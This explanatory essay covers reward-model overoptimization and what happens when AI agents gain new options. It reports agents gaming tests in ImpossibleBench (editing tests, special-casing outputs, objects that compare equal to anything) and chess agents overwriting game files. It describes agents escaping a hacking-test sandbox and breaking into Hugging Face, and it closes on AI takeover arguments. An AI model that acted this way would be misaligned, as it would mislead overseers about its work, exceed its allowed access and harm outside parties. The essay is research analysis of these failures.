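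Yu and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K with all three reward models they tried. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) found it with several models writing the answers. As n grew, the reward model's score for the chosen answer kept rising, while accuracy rose and then fell.

Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n can get worse once n passes a threshold, even if the reward model's average error is small. This is partly because good answers may be rare. Suppose true quality runs from 0 to 1, the best answer comes up once in 1,000 draws, and the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.01. Their theorem then implies that any method of choosing answers can fall short of the best by about 0.08 in the worst case. If the best answer came up once in 100,000 draws, the shortfall could be about 0.8.

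### The curve of rise and fall

Tests with known answers cover only questions that someone can check. For open-ended requests, researchers usually use a large reward model, called the *gold* model, in place of human judgment. It compares pairs of answers, and the researchers train smaller reward models on these comparisons. A smaller model then serves as the proxy for the goal, which is the gold model's score.

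Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the best-known version of this design. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. In the main comparison, each proxy learned from 90,000 comparisons, and a model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the answers. For best-of-n, they found that the average gold score fits the formula

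R = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gain over an ordinary answer, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the selected answers differ from the model's usual ones. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm, and it grows by only about 2.3 each time n grows tenfold.

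The curve is a parabola. It starts at zero, peaks at d = α/2β with a gain of α²/4β, and returns to zero at d = α/β. The table below sets α to 1 and compares two invented values of β.

| Number of answers | d | Gain with β = 0.25 | Gain with β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.69 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.91 |

The gain peaks at a little over 100 answers with the larger β, but would not peak until about 24 million with the smaller one. Gao and colleagues found that β falls smoothly as the proxy gets larger, so with a larger reward model the gain peaks higher and after more selection. They chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it with up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted only to known results.

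They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because normally distributed noise alone would not cause it. They suggest that the proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, as in the earlier example of the assistant that keeps adding paragraphs. In other experiments, they had seen optimized models write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

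They also found that a more capable model exploited its proxy about as much as a less capable one. When a model with 6 billion parameters wrote the answers instead of one with 1.2 billion, the gold score started higher and gained less from selection. But it peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. They tried only these two sizes, and they warn that none of their models could manipulate the proxy deliberately and that the curve may not hold for models that can.

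Gao and colleagues also trained the writing model itself by reinforcement learning against the same proxies, instead of only lengthening the list of answers to choose from. The gold score again rose and then fell, following d(α − β log d), where d is the distance from the original model. This distance was a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning moved the model much further for a similar gain. At equal proxy scores the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

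### How much selection the training data supports

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better results, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one and test it with newer models. In their theory, the true values of the answers are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average gain over an ordinary answer then satisfies

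gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that would suit a given request. The part with K limits what selection can achieve even with perfect ratings. For the best of 1,000 answers, this limit is 3.44σ, slightly above the 3.24σ that perfect selection achieves. The other part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. About 2pM of these suit the request, and the data contain no information about other suitable answers.

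If p is 1%, 600 comparisons limit the gain to about 2.3σ, and drawing more than about 34 answers does not raise that limit. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is about 4.2σ and stops rising at about 16,000 answers. A developer who gives an assistant more computing power to draft answers may therefore also need more human feedback for the extra drafts to help. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it does not by itself predict that the gain will fall once the limit stops rising.

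Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per request. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. The first two results are too close to show clearly which logarithmic formula is better for that proxy, but the square-root version fitted the larger proxies significantly better. Under either formula, the benefit of more feedback grows very slowly. The experiments measured the height of each peak but not how many answers it took to reach it, so the advice about how far to select is less well tested.

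Adding a safety filter may not solve the problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines systems that discard answers a learned filter labels unsafe, then pick the remaining answer that a reward model rates highest. The filter wrongly accepts some unsafe answers. If the reward model also tends to rate those highly, generating more answers makes the system more likely to pick an unsafe one.

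### Whether a decline has to come

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways the true reward can change as n, the number of answers best-of-n selects from, grows. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. In one set of experiments, they trained small proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong, and used them to select from up to 12,600 answers per request. The true reward rose and then fell in some runs but not all, so this pattern is common with best-of-n but not guaranteed.

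They also state a theorem that the true reward can change direction at most once, as long as it is bounded and not negative. That is too general, because in the earlier example of a rare bug that adds 100 points to a rating, the average value rises, falls and then rises again as the number of drafts grows. Shifting the values above zero and capping the most extreme ones would not change this. The theorem holds if the average true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. Even then, a curve that has only risen so far may still turn down.

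## Language-model agents that gained access to the measure itself

In Pan and colleagues' simulators, and in best-of-n, an agent could raise its score only by driving, playing or writing differently, but coding agents can often access the program that computes their score. Programmers check code with *unit tests*, short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They usually keep these tests in the same project as the code, so an agent that can edit the code can often edit the tests too, much as the assistant in the ratings example could edit the ratings database.

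Unlike ratings, a set of tests has a top score, because no program can do better than pass them all. If an agent can solve the task honestly, its solution already gets that score, and editing the tests can only match it. Editing the tests scores higher than every honest option only when no honest solution passes every test.

### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately created this situation in *ImpossibleBench*. They took tasks from two coding benchmarks and had a language model rewrite the tests to conflict with the written description of what the code should do. In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong, so a test might require 5 where the description implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5. The researchers told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was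 flawed.

| What the agent does | Ordinary task | Impossible task |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the description | Passes | Fails |
| Edits the tests or tricks them | Passes | Passes |

An agent can pass an impossible task only by departing from the description, so Zhong and colleagues call the share of such tasks it passes its *cheating rate*. For each version, they made 349 tasks from SWE-bench, where an agent repairs a real software project with many files, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, where it writes a single function. They discarded any rewritten SWE-bench test that the original solution or the unrepaired code could pass.

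On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, but on only three tasks (2.9%) in the one-off LiveCodeBench set. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7, and GPT-4.1 cheated so rarely on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks that there were only 13 cases to classify. Newer systems have replaced all of these models, so the exact rates are less informative than the comparisons between conditions.

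The agents cheated in four ways. Some edited the tests. Some wrote code that detected a test and returned the output needed to pass it, which programmers call *special-casing*. Some counted how often the tests called a function, so that it could return different outputs for the same input. Others returned an object programmed to count as equal to whatever the test compared it with. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating runs, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of theirs.

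Some of this may be misunderstanding. In one run, the task was to stop a program from using outdated names for two settings, but the rewritten test required an outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 did what the test required and said this kept the program compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misread the task. In real projects, tests are often more precise than the description, so trusting them can be reasonable. This defence is weaker for the conflicting version, where no ordinary program could satisfy both tests.

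### The same models with fewer options

The comparison closest to the change from A0 to A1 varied only what the agents could do with the tests on the SWE-bench tasks.

| Access to the tests | Cheating | Performance on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | About half of conflicting tasks for GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Normal |
| Read only | Edits stop working, but the other methods still work | Normal |
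| Hidden | Near zero | Lower |

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the same models almost stopped passing impossible tasks. Most of the few passes seemed to come from code general enough to handle unexpected tests. Neither the models nor the measure had changed, so the difference must have come from what the agents could see and do.

Hiding a test prevents the agent from editing it and from knowing which answer would pass. The agent could still write code that returns a particular wrong answer, but it would have to guess which one. In the terms used earlier for POWER, the special-casing option is still possible but no longer known. Read-only access prevents only the editing. Before computing an agent's score, Zhong and colleagues restored any test it had changed, so editing didn't raise the score. This worked best on models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing, and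 less well on models that had other ways to cheat.

The cheating rate is near zero partly because it counts only successful attempts, so an agent that tried to cheat and failed would count the same as an honest one. The result therefore fits the claim that an agent with a bad proxy can be harmless while it lacks the harmful option, but it gives no reason to trust the agent once it has that option.

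Hiding the tests also made agents worse at ordinary tasks, since a programmer who can read the tests has a better idea of what the code must do. The access that helped agents do good work also let them cheat, so a developer could not remove the risk without hurting performance. Read-only access avoided the drop in performance but left some ways to cheat.

A fuller set of tools raised both honest performance and cheating on the SWE-bench tasks. On LiveCodeBench, it raised cheating for most models, even where honest performance fell. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the models were more inclined to cheat in this setting because developers had mostly trained the models with such tools. If so, the increase came from training as well as the added options.

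### An extra option that reduced cheating

Instructions can change what an agent chooses without changing its options. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. Both prompts forbade changes to the tests, but the strictest also told the agent to stop if the tests were inconsistent and not to shape its code to pass them. The agents had no tools in this setup and could only submit code, so GPT-5's high rate shows that an agent can cheat without editing the tests.

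Stricter wording helped much less on SWE-bench. It lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

Normally, when a submission failed, the agent received the error messages and had to continue. Zhong and colleagues then let it end the run by flagging the task for a human. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

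An agent that cared only about passing the tests would never flag a task, because flagging gives up any chance of a pass. GPT-5 and o3 flagged tasks often, so picking the option with the highest proxy score does not describe their behavior well. Perhaps they cheated partly because they were repeatedly prompted to try again and had no honest way to finish. Repeated attempts did raise the average cheating rate across all models from 33% to 38%, but they also raised the pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%.

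A study by Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found cheating outside programming. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers told language models to beat Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and gave them a command line for entering moves. Many of the models overwrote the game's files or used Stockfish to choose their own moves. This task too was close to impossible for a language model to complete honestly.

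More recent data show how many such options exist. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) uses a collection of agent runs on command-line tasks that includes 3,632 rewarded hacks. The agents had instructions to hack, so the collection provides little evidence of how often they would do so unprompted.

Belenky and colleagues trained small models to detect the hacks. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector given an agent's written reasoning caught 83% of them. A detector given only the task, the commands and their output caught 23%, and the hacks it missed consisted mostly of ordinary file browsing. Developers would therefore struggle to remove these options by banning particular commands, because honest work requires the same ones.

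### The break-in at Hugging Face

In ImpossibleBench, the researchers decided what the agents could access, whereas agents at OpenAI expanded their own access in July 2026. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the open internet, but many of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal service, gained internet access, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

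METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. According to OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, the agents obtained Hugging Face credentials, some private data and four private code repositories.

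Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Like the agents in ImpossibleBench, an agent with an impossible task could not pass honestly.

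Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task without using the specified weakness. They did not simply submit it, because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check their records and reject flags obtained any other way. METR believes that OpenAI's version ran no such check, so the calculated flag would have earned a perfect score.

The agents therefore passed over an option that would have earned the highest possible score on the real measure, and did something far more harmful to learn about a check that did not exist. An agent can choose only based on the score it expects, so to predict which new options it will pick, developers need to know what it believes about the measure as well as how the measure works.

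Early accounts gave a simpler motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI's technical report also says that they tried to cheat by finding solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. It examined 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of July 11, in the hour when joining peaked:

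| Reason for joining (an agent could have several) | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of these agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30% by solutions or records. These motives are hard to separate, because a record of another agent's attempt might both contain a solution and show how the scorer treated it. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the agents' reasons and did not have time to check the results carefully. That model had taken part in the incident, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing.

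In the period it studied, METR found no case in which the agents gained a general way to fool the scorer. This incident therefore differs from the database edit, where the harmful action itself produces the high score. The agents did harm at Hugging Face by collecting information and access that might later help with the score. The equivalent in the ratings example would be an assistant that breaks into another company hoping to learn how the ratings system works.

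### Other explanations

Factors other than wider access could also explain the cheating. The agents' training may have rewarded it, their instructions may have encouraged it, the environment may have been badly set up, or the agents may have become more skilled.

In ImpossibleBench, models cheated less when the tests were hidden. Most of the explanations above can't account for that drop, because the models had the same training and skill in every condition, and the researchers told them not to change the tests. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 cheated at very different rates with the same access, so although access made cheating possible, something else, most likely training, determined how often a model cheated.

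The Hugging Face incident has no equally clean comparison. OpenAI shut down the research model that powered about 95% of the agents involved, and METR could not run experiments on it.

Training is the strongest rival explanation in that case. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more common during training runs that contributed to the research model. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software that it could test but not see. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it, and was rewarded.

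In the second step of the argument about power, training leaves the proxy unconstrained on new options. Here, though, training had already rewarded options of this general kind. A grader that fails to distinguish cheating from honest work is still a flawed proxy, but this flaw existed before the agents reached Hugging Face. Retraining an agent after its access widens would make the problem worse if the grader rewarded the cheats. The evidence on training comes only from OpenAI, because METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

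The instructions did not directly invite the attack, since they allowed the agents to exploit only the specified weakness and said that other approaches would fail. METR found that some agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task, and it found none that concluded it was within it. Still, the agents were taking a hacking test with some safeguards switched off, and a quarter of those in METR's sample had assignments from other agents, which they may have treated as instructions.

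OpenAI later tested how often a model attacks off-limits systems during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers use. This suggests the setup mattered a great deal, as the wording of the prompt did in ImpossibleBench. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

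Agents with separate tasks in the environment shared one internal service, which did not keep their activity apart and had security holes that nobody had known about. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on signs that its models were getting out of their test environments.

These flaws support the options-based explanation because they show that the agents had more options than OpenAI believed. They don't explain why the agents used the access. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it. METR also describes one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out, so having access did not force an agent to use it.

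Skill is the hardest explanation to separate from access, because the agents gained much of their access by being skilled. A weaker model in the same environment would probably not have found the security holes, so the isolation would have worked. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets could be more likely to join the message board, perhaps because they searched longer or had more time to give up on honest methods.

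To separate the effects of training and access, OpenAI would need to give the same tasks in the same flawed environment to two equally skilled models, only one of which had been rewarded for cheating. To measure the effect of access, it would need to run the same model with and without the shared service. If both models attacked outside systems only when the service was available, that would favour the explanation that they did so because they had more options. If only the model rewarded for cheating did so, access would still be necessary, but training would be mainly at fault.

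## Sugar, contraception and other options that natural selection never tested

The agents in these experiments gained fairly small additions to what they could do, such as a finer accelerator or a route onto the internet. Writers on AI alignment often look to human history for a larger example. People's desires evolved when they had few options, and technology then gave them many more.

In this comparison, reproductive success corresponds to the intended goal, V. Natural selection has no intentions, but genes spread when their carriers left more surviving offspring, so reproductive success determined which desires became common. Those desires correspond to the proxy, U, because people act on them.

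A liking for sweetness is the usual example. The sweet foods that people's distant ancestors could find, such as ripe fruit and honey, were mostly good sources of energy, so those who liked them ate well without knowing anything about nutrition. Much later, people invented ice cream, which combines sugar and fat as few wild foods do, and sucralose, which is hundreds of times sweeter than sugar but supplies almost no energy.

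A bowl of ice cream would have been good for a hungry ancestor. The harm comes from how much of it people can now eat, as with the assistant whose answers grew too long. Sucralose, by contrast, tastes sweet but provides no nourishment in any amount. Someone who already eats too much sugar may still be healthier for switching to it, so its effect on health depends on what else the person eats.

People also don't take as much sweetness as they can get. Sucralose, an intense sweetener, is easy to buy, but hardly anyone wants to eat it by the spoonful. People like sweetness most at a moderate strength and want other tastes too, so their preference differs from a proxy that keeps rising as sweetness increases.

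In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, another page from the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that almost all modern food options are "extreme" compared with those of our ancestors. They conclude that it should not reassure us if an AI misbehaves only in extreme cases, because a superintelligent AI would have extreme options all the time. But frozen peas and vitamin-enriched bread are also unlike anything our ancestors ate, and they are good for people, so the argument also needs a reason to expect that the AI will pick harmful options.

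### Sex without children

For most of human history, sexual desire led to children because people had few reliable ways to prevent pregnancy. Contraception is old, though. According to a footnote in Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), an essay that disputes the whole comparison, forms of condom are at least 5,000 years old and many premodern peoples knew of herbal methods. Modern methods work better and reach far more people.

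Contraception is not a proxy extreme, because sex with a condom is no more pleasurable than sex without one. If people cared only about sex, they would have no reason to use contraception. They use it because they also care about their health, their money, their time and the children they already have. Contraception is more like Pan and colleagues' cars with finer control, which served the goal worse without scoring higher on the proxy.

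In the early 1960s, women worldwide had about five children each on average. A commenter on Cannell's essay puts the current average at 2.3, slightly above the 2.1 usually given for a stable population. At 2.3, each generation would be about 10% larger than the one before.

Contraception is not the only cause of this fall. Commenters on the essay also point to economic development and to careers in which people lose more by taking time out for children. Parents also need fewer births to reach a given family size when more children survive. Contraception is partly just how people act on these reasons. Isolating its effect would require comparing people who want the same number of children and differ only in whether they can get contraceptives.

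### Gull chicks and beer bottles

Biologists have tested more directly whether animals prefer artificial things to the natural ones their instincts evolved for. In the best-known case, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied herring gulls. A newly hatched chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent responds by bringing up food. In 1950, Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck reported that chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which looked quite unlike a gull's head. Biologists call this a *supernormal stimulus* because it gets a stronger response than the natural one.

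Later researchers found problems with some of Tinbergen's gull work. In his original data, chicks pecked more at a model with a black spot than at one with a red spot. He later attributed this to having shown the red model more often than the others, and he adjusted the data without running the corrected experiment. ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran both versions. Chicks preferred red when they saw all the models equally often, and they lost interest in the red model when they saw it more often than the rest. Tinbergen's explanation was therefore about right, though he had not measured the numbers he published. The problem with the spot data does not affect his result with the rod.

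Ross-Smith (2009) retested the rod with a related species in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, and points out that Tinbergen and Perdeck never tested their result statistically. She presented a striped red rod and card models of a gull's head to chicks that had hatched in an incubator and never seen a parent. The size of the effect varied widely between her experiments.

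| Experiment | Pecks at the rod in 30 seconds | Pecks at a model head in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Rod against heads seen from the side and from below | 21.7 | 17.1 (side view) |
| Rod against heads with one exaggerated feature | 20.9 | 10.4 |
| Rod against heads with three exaggerated features | 22.0 | 20.1 (no significant difference) |

Ross-Smith suggests that the chicks in the last experiment met so many attractive models that they pecked harder at everything. The white stripes mattered most, followed by the red colour. More exaggeration did not always get a stronger response. Chicks pecked 13.3 times at a rod 1 mm thick, 18.6 times at one of 4.5 mm and 15.7 times at one of 12 mm.

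It is also uncertain what the rod exaggerates. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembled the parent's bill as a crouching chick sees it from below, but Ross-Smith found little support for this, since chicks pecked no more at a head seen from below than at one seen from the side. She found some evidence that the rod instead appeals to a taste for worm-like food, but could not rule out that the preference is an accident of how the chicks' nervous systems work. The rod did not harm any of the chicks either. These experiments show that an instinct can respond most strongly to an option outside its normal range, but not how much an animal would lose by following that instinct.

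The loss is clearer for the Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli*. Gwynne and Rentz reported in *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983) that males were trying to mate with beer bottles, and suggested that they were responding to the colour of the glass and the way light reflected off small bumps on it. According to WGBH's *the love that dared not speak its name of a beetle for* (2013), the beer did not attract the males, because the bottles had long been dry and the males did not gather at the open end.

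After finding the first beetles by chance, Gwynne and Rentz set out four bottles on open ground. In their account, quoted in KUNC's *the love that dared not speak its name of a beetle for* (2013), two of the bottles had attracted beetles within 30 minutes. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left unless the researchers removed them. One stayed while ants bit his genitals. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Rentz recalls ants dragging beetles off the bottles and pieces of many beetles lying around the more attractive bottles.

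The test involved only six males and four bottles, and the males had no live female to choose instead. It shows that the males would court a bottle and stay there despite serious harm to themselves, but not that they preferred bottles to females or that the species had fewer young as a result.

### Who made the new options

The beetles' case is closer to a change of inputs than a gain in power. People threw bottles away, and male beetles responded to these new objects with their old behavior. The males could bring about almost nothing that they couldn't before. The gull chicks likewise faced objects that researchers had put in front of them. Humans, in contrast, worked out how to make things that had not existed.

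| New option | What it offers | What it lacks | Who introduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped red rod | Markings to peck at | Food | Researchers |
| Beer bottle | The look of a female beetle | Offspring | People who left it there |
| Sucralose | Sweetness | Energy | People |
| Contraception | Sex | Children | People |

This difference affects which new options appear. The bottles attracted beetles by accident, and most litter does not attract them. An ice cream maker, however, tries many recipes and keeps the ones people like best, which amounts to best-of-n with customers as the raters. An agent that invents its own options likewise searches for those that satisfy its desires, so proxy extremes should be much more common among its inventions than among objects it comes across.

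Even the human case is mixed, because the inventor and the eater are usually different people. A shopper in front of a freezer full of ice cream didn't create that choice, and the company that did wants to make money. This adds an element of adversarial Goodhart, as when a cuckoo chick's large, colourful mouth gets other birds to feed it. The ratings assistant resembles the shopper, while the OpenAI agents that found their own way onto the internet were more like inventors.

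### How training an AI differs

Several differences between natural selection and AI training weaken the comparison. For example, Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that selection could not have given early humans a desire for genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. It could only shape desires for things they could recognize, such as sweet food and attractive partners. An AI that learns from vast amounts of human writing probably has concepts of honesty and helpfulness early in its training, so later training may be able to direct its motives at them.

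An argument by Soares, quoted in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), seems to count against this. He points out that people can now reason about genetic fitness, yet they don't eat or have sex for its sake, so having a concept is evidently not enough to make anyone want the thing. But people learned about fitness only after their desires had formed, whereas Carlsmith's point is that in an AI the concept comes first. The human case is therefore weak evidence about how training works when the concept comes before the desires.

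Carlsmith accepts that an AI can understand honesty without caring about it. His argument applies to the wrong goals as well as the right one. The ratings assistant has probably read a great deal about ratings and approval, so "get high ratings" is as available to it as "help the user", and having both concepts early does not determine which one training reinforces.

He also complains that people who worry about alignment count cases of bad behaviour in new situations as evidence but overlook the many cases of good behaviour. This is a fair point about how AI systems handle unfamiliar requests. He compares them with image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use outside their training data even though they make some mistakes no human would. But unlike an agent, which chooses its actions, a classifier doesn't choose the images it is given.

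Unlike natural selection, developers can also plan ahead. Natural selection acts only on what has already happened to some organism, so it could not have prepared anyone for sucralose. Developers can train an assistant on a mock ratings database before they give it access to the real one, though OpenAI could not prepare a model this way for security holes it did not know about.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers animal breeding a closer comparison to AI training than natural selection, because developers deliberately shape what they train. He expects that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely stay friendly across the present range of human behaviour. He thinks that if the friendliest and smartest people of each generation ran the breeding carefully, it would plausibly fail only at a level far beyond current human abilities.

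Breeders who selected pugs and bulldogs for flat faces also gave them breathing problems. A trait that nobody selects against can go wrong unnoticed, and developers may not know which traits of an AI they are failing to check. AIs are also less familiar to developers than dogs are to breeders. But developers can correct a network on billions of examples, which gives them much finer control over its behaviour than any breeder has over a dog's. Analogies can't settle this dispute, because the answer depends on how neural networks generalize from their training examples.

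*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* questions whether an AI's options would widen suddenly. It grants that human abilities grew rapidly on an evolutionary timescale, but argues that this happened for reasons specific to evolution and is no reason to expect the same of AI. If an AI's options widen gradually, developers have more chances to test it, but this would not help with an option that does serious damage the first time the AI uses it.

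### Whether humans failed by evolution's measure

Cannell denies that the human case is a failure. He measures a species' success by how many copies of its genes exist, and on a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1, he puts humans above 10,000. In his view, only this score matters, even if people think about food and sex instead of fitness. He also argues that if intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find ruins left by intelligent animals that died out, and we know of none. This last argument is weak, since we also know of no other species that built cities and survived.

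Critics in the comments reply that he uses the wrong measure, because selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even if the total falls. Suppose carriers of a gene always have 0.1 more children than non-carriers, but the gene's spread through the whole population reduces everyone's number of children by one. The average falls from 3 children to 2.1, yet the gene spreads because carriers have more children than non-carriers at every stage. By this measure, people who could raise five children and choose to have one are doing badly, however many humans there are.

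Cannell answers that selection also acts on larger groups, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure. One critic objects that this picks the target after seeing the result, which would let any search count as a success.

Another commenter expects natural selection to close the gap. If one group averages 1.5 children and another of equal size averages 3, the second will be 32 times as large after five generations, as long as children stay in the group they were born into. People would then want children more or care less about sex. But five generations take more than a century, and many children leave their group. Others in the discussion doubt that selection can keep up with technology and culture. Developers can retrain an AI much faster, unless it has gained the means to stop them.

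Much of this disagreement comes from people making two different comparisons. The first is with the past. Technology gave people farming and medicine as well as contraception, and together these left far more humans alive than before, so the wider set of options raised V if V is a head count. The second is with what people could do now, and here the shortfall is enormous. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible could donate to sperm banks for as long as they would take him, but very few men have any such ambition. Cannell is right about the first comparison, and his critics are right about the second. The assistant that spent 12 hours polishing a report also did better than its old result and far worse than its best possible one, while the database edit fails both comparisons.

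We also can't estimate from human history how often desires stop leading to the results they used to track. Humans are a single case, and writers choose sweetness and sex as examples because technology did separate those desires from their old results. Thirst still leads people to drink water, fear of heights still keeps them from falling, and most parents still look after their children, though technology has changed the options around all three. Nobody has listed all human desires and counted how many went wrong, and even that count would describe brains shaped by natural selection, with no developer choosing the training examples. Sweeteners and condoms show that a wider set of options can separate a desire from the result that once made it useful, but not how likely this is to happen to an AI.

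## The argument in accounts of AI takeover

People who expect an AI takeover often apply the same argument about proxies and options to a far larger gain in power than contraception or a database login provides. In their accounts, an AI becomes able to do almost anything physics allows, and people can no longer stop it.

### Proxies and the options that expose them

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains some of the best-known examples. An AI whose goal is to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Another AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by behaving roughly as the sponsor intended, but later it can implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. The proxies are smiles and pleasure, and in both cases the new option is direct control over a person's body.

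In a similar thought experiment, an AI learns to treat cancer from records of operations, each with a score for how few cancerous cells remained. The surgeons in the records used scalpels. The AI could get a better score with a laser, and an even better one by dissolving the patient in acid. Using acid takes no great power. Any surgeon could have done it, but none did, because surgeons want their patients to live. Records of human work therefore leave out options that people had but would never consider, as well as options they lacked.

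In *AI 2027*, a scenario written as a best guess about the near future, training gives an AI several drives instead of one written goal, including a drive to present its results in the best possible light. A weak AI can satisfy that drive by doing good work and describing it favourably, but an AI that controlled the people who judge its results could satisfy it without doing the work.

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) includes a story about an AI called Sable, but the book's argument doesn't depend on any particular proxy. According to *IABIED Book Review*, they expect an advanced AI's preferences to be complicated, almost impossible to predict and very unlikely to match ours. In their account, gaining power would let the AI put the world's matter and energy to whatever use it prefers.

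The review compares their confidence to predicting that a given lottery ticket will lose, which anyone can do without knowing which ticket will win. This comparison works only if training picks goals almost at random. But training favours goals that lead to good behaviour, at least over the options it covers, so the odds are probably better than a lottery's, though nobody knows by how much.

In these examples, power is a means to a high proxy score and not part of the proxy itself. *The Problem* (2025), an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person who gets in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. The ratings assistant would have the same reason to stop the company from restoring its database. A takeover account therefore has to claim both that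 the options with the highest proxy scores harm people and that power over people helps the AI reach those options or keep what it gains from them.

### "Practically every choice becomes extreme"

Yudkowsky and Soares put the argument most strongly in the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, on the page that compares an AI's options with modern food. Once an AI is superintelligent, they write, "practically every choice becomes extreme". With the parts of the argument that the book supplies elsewhere, the premises are roughly these:

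1. A superintelligent AI will have options that no person or AI has had before, including technology it invents.
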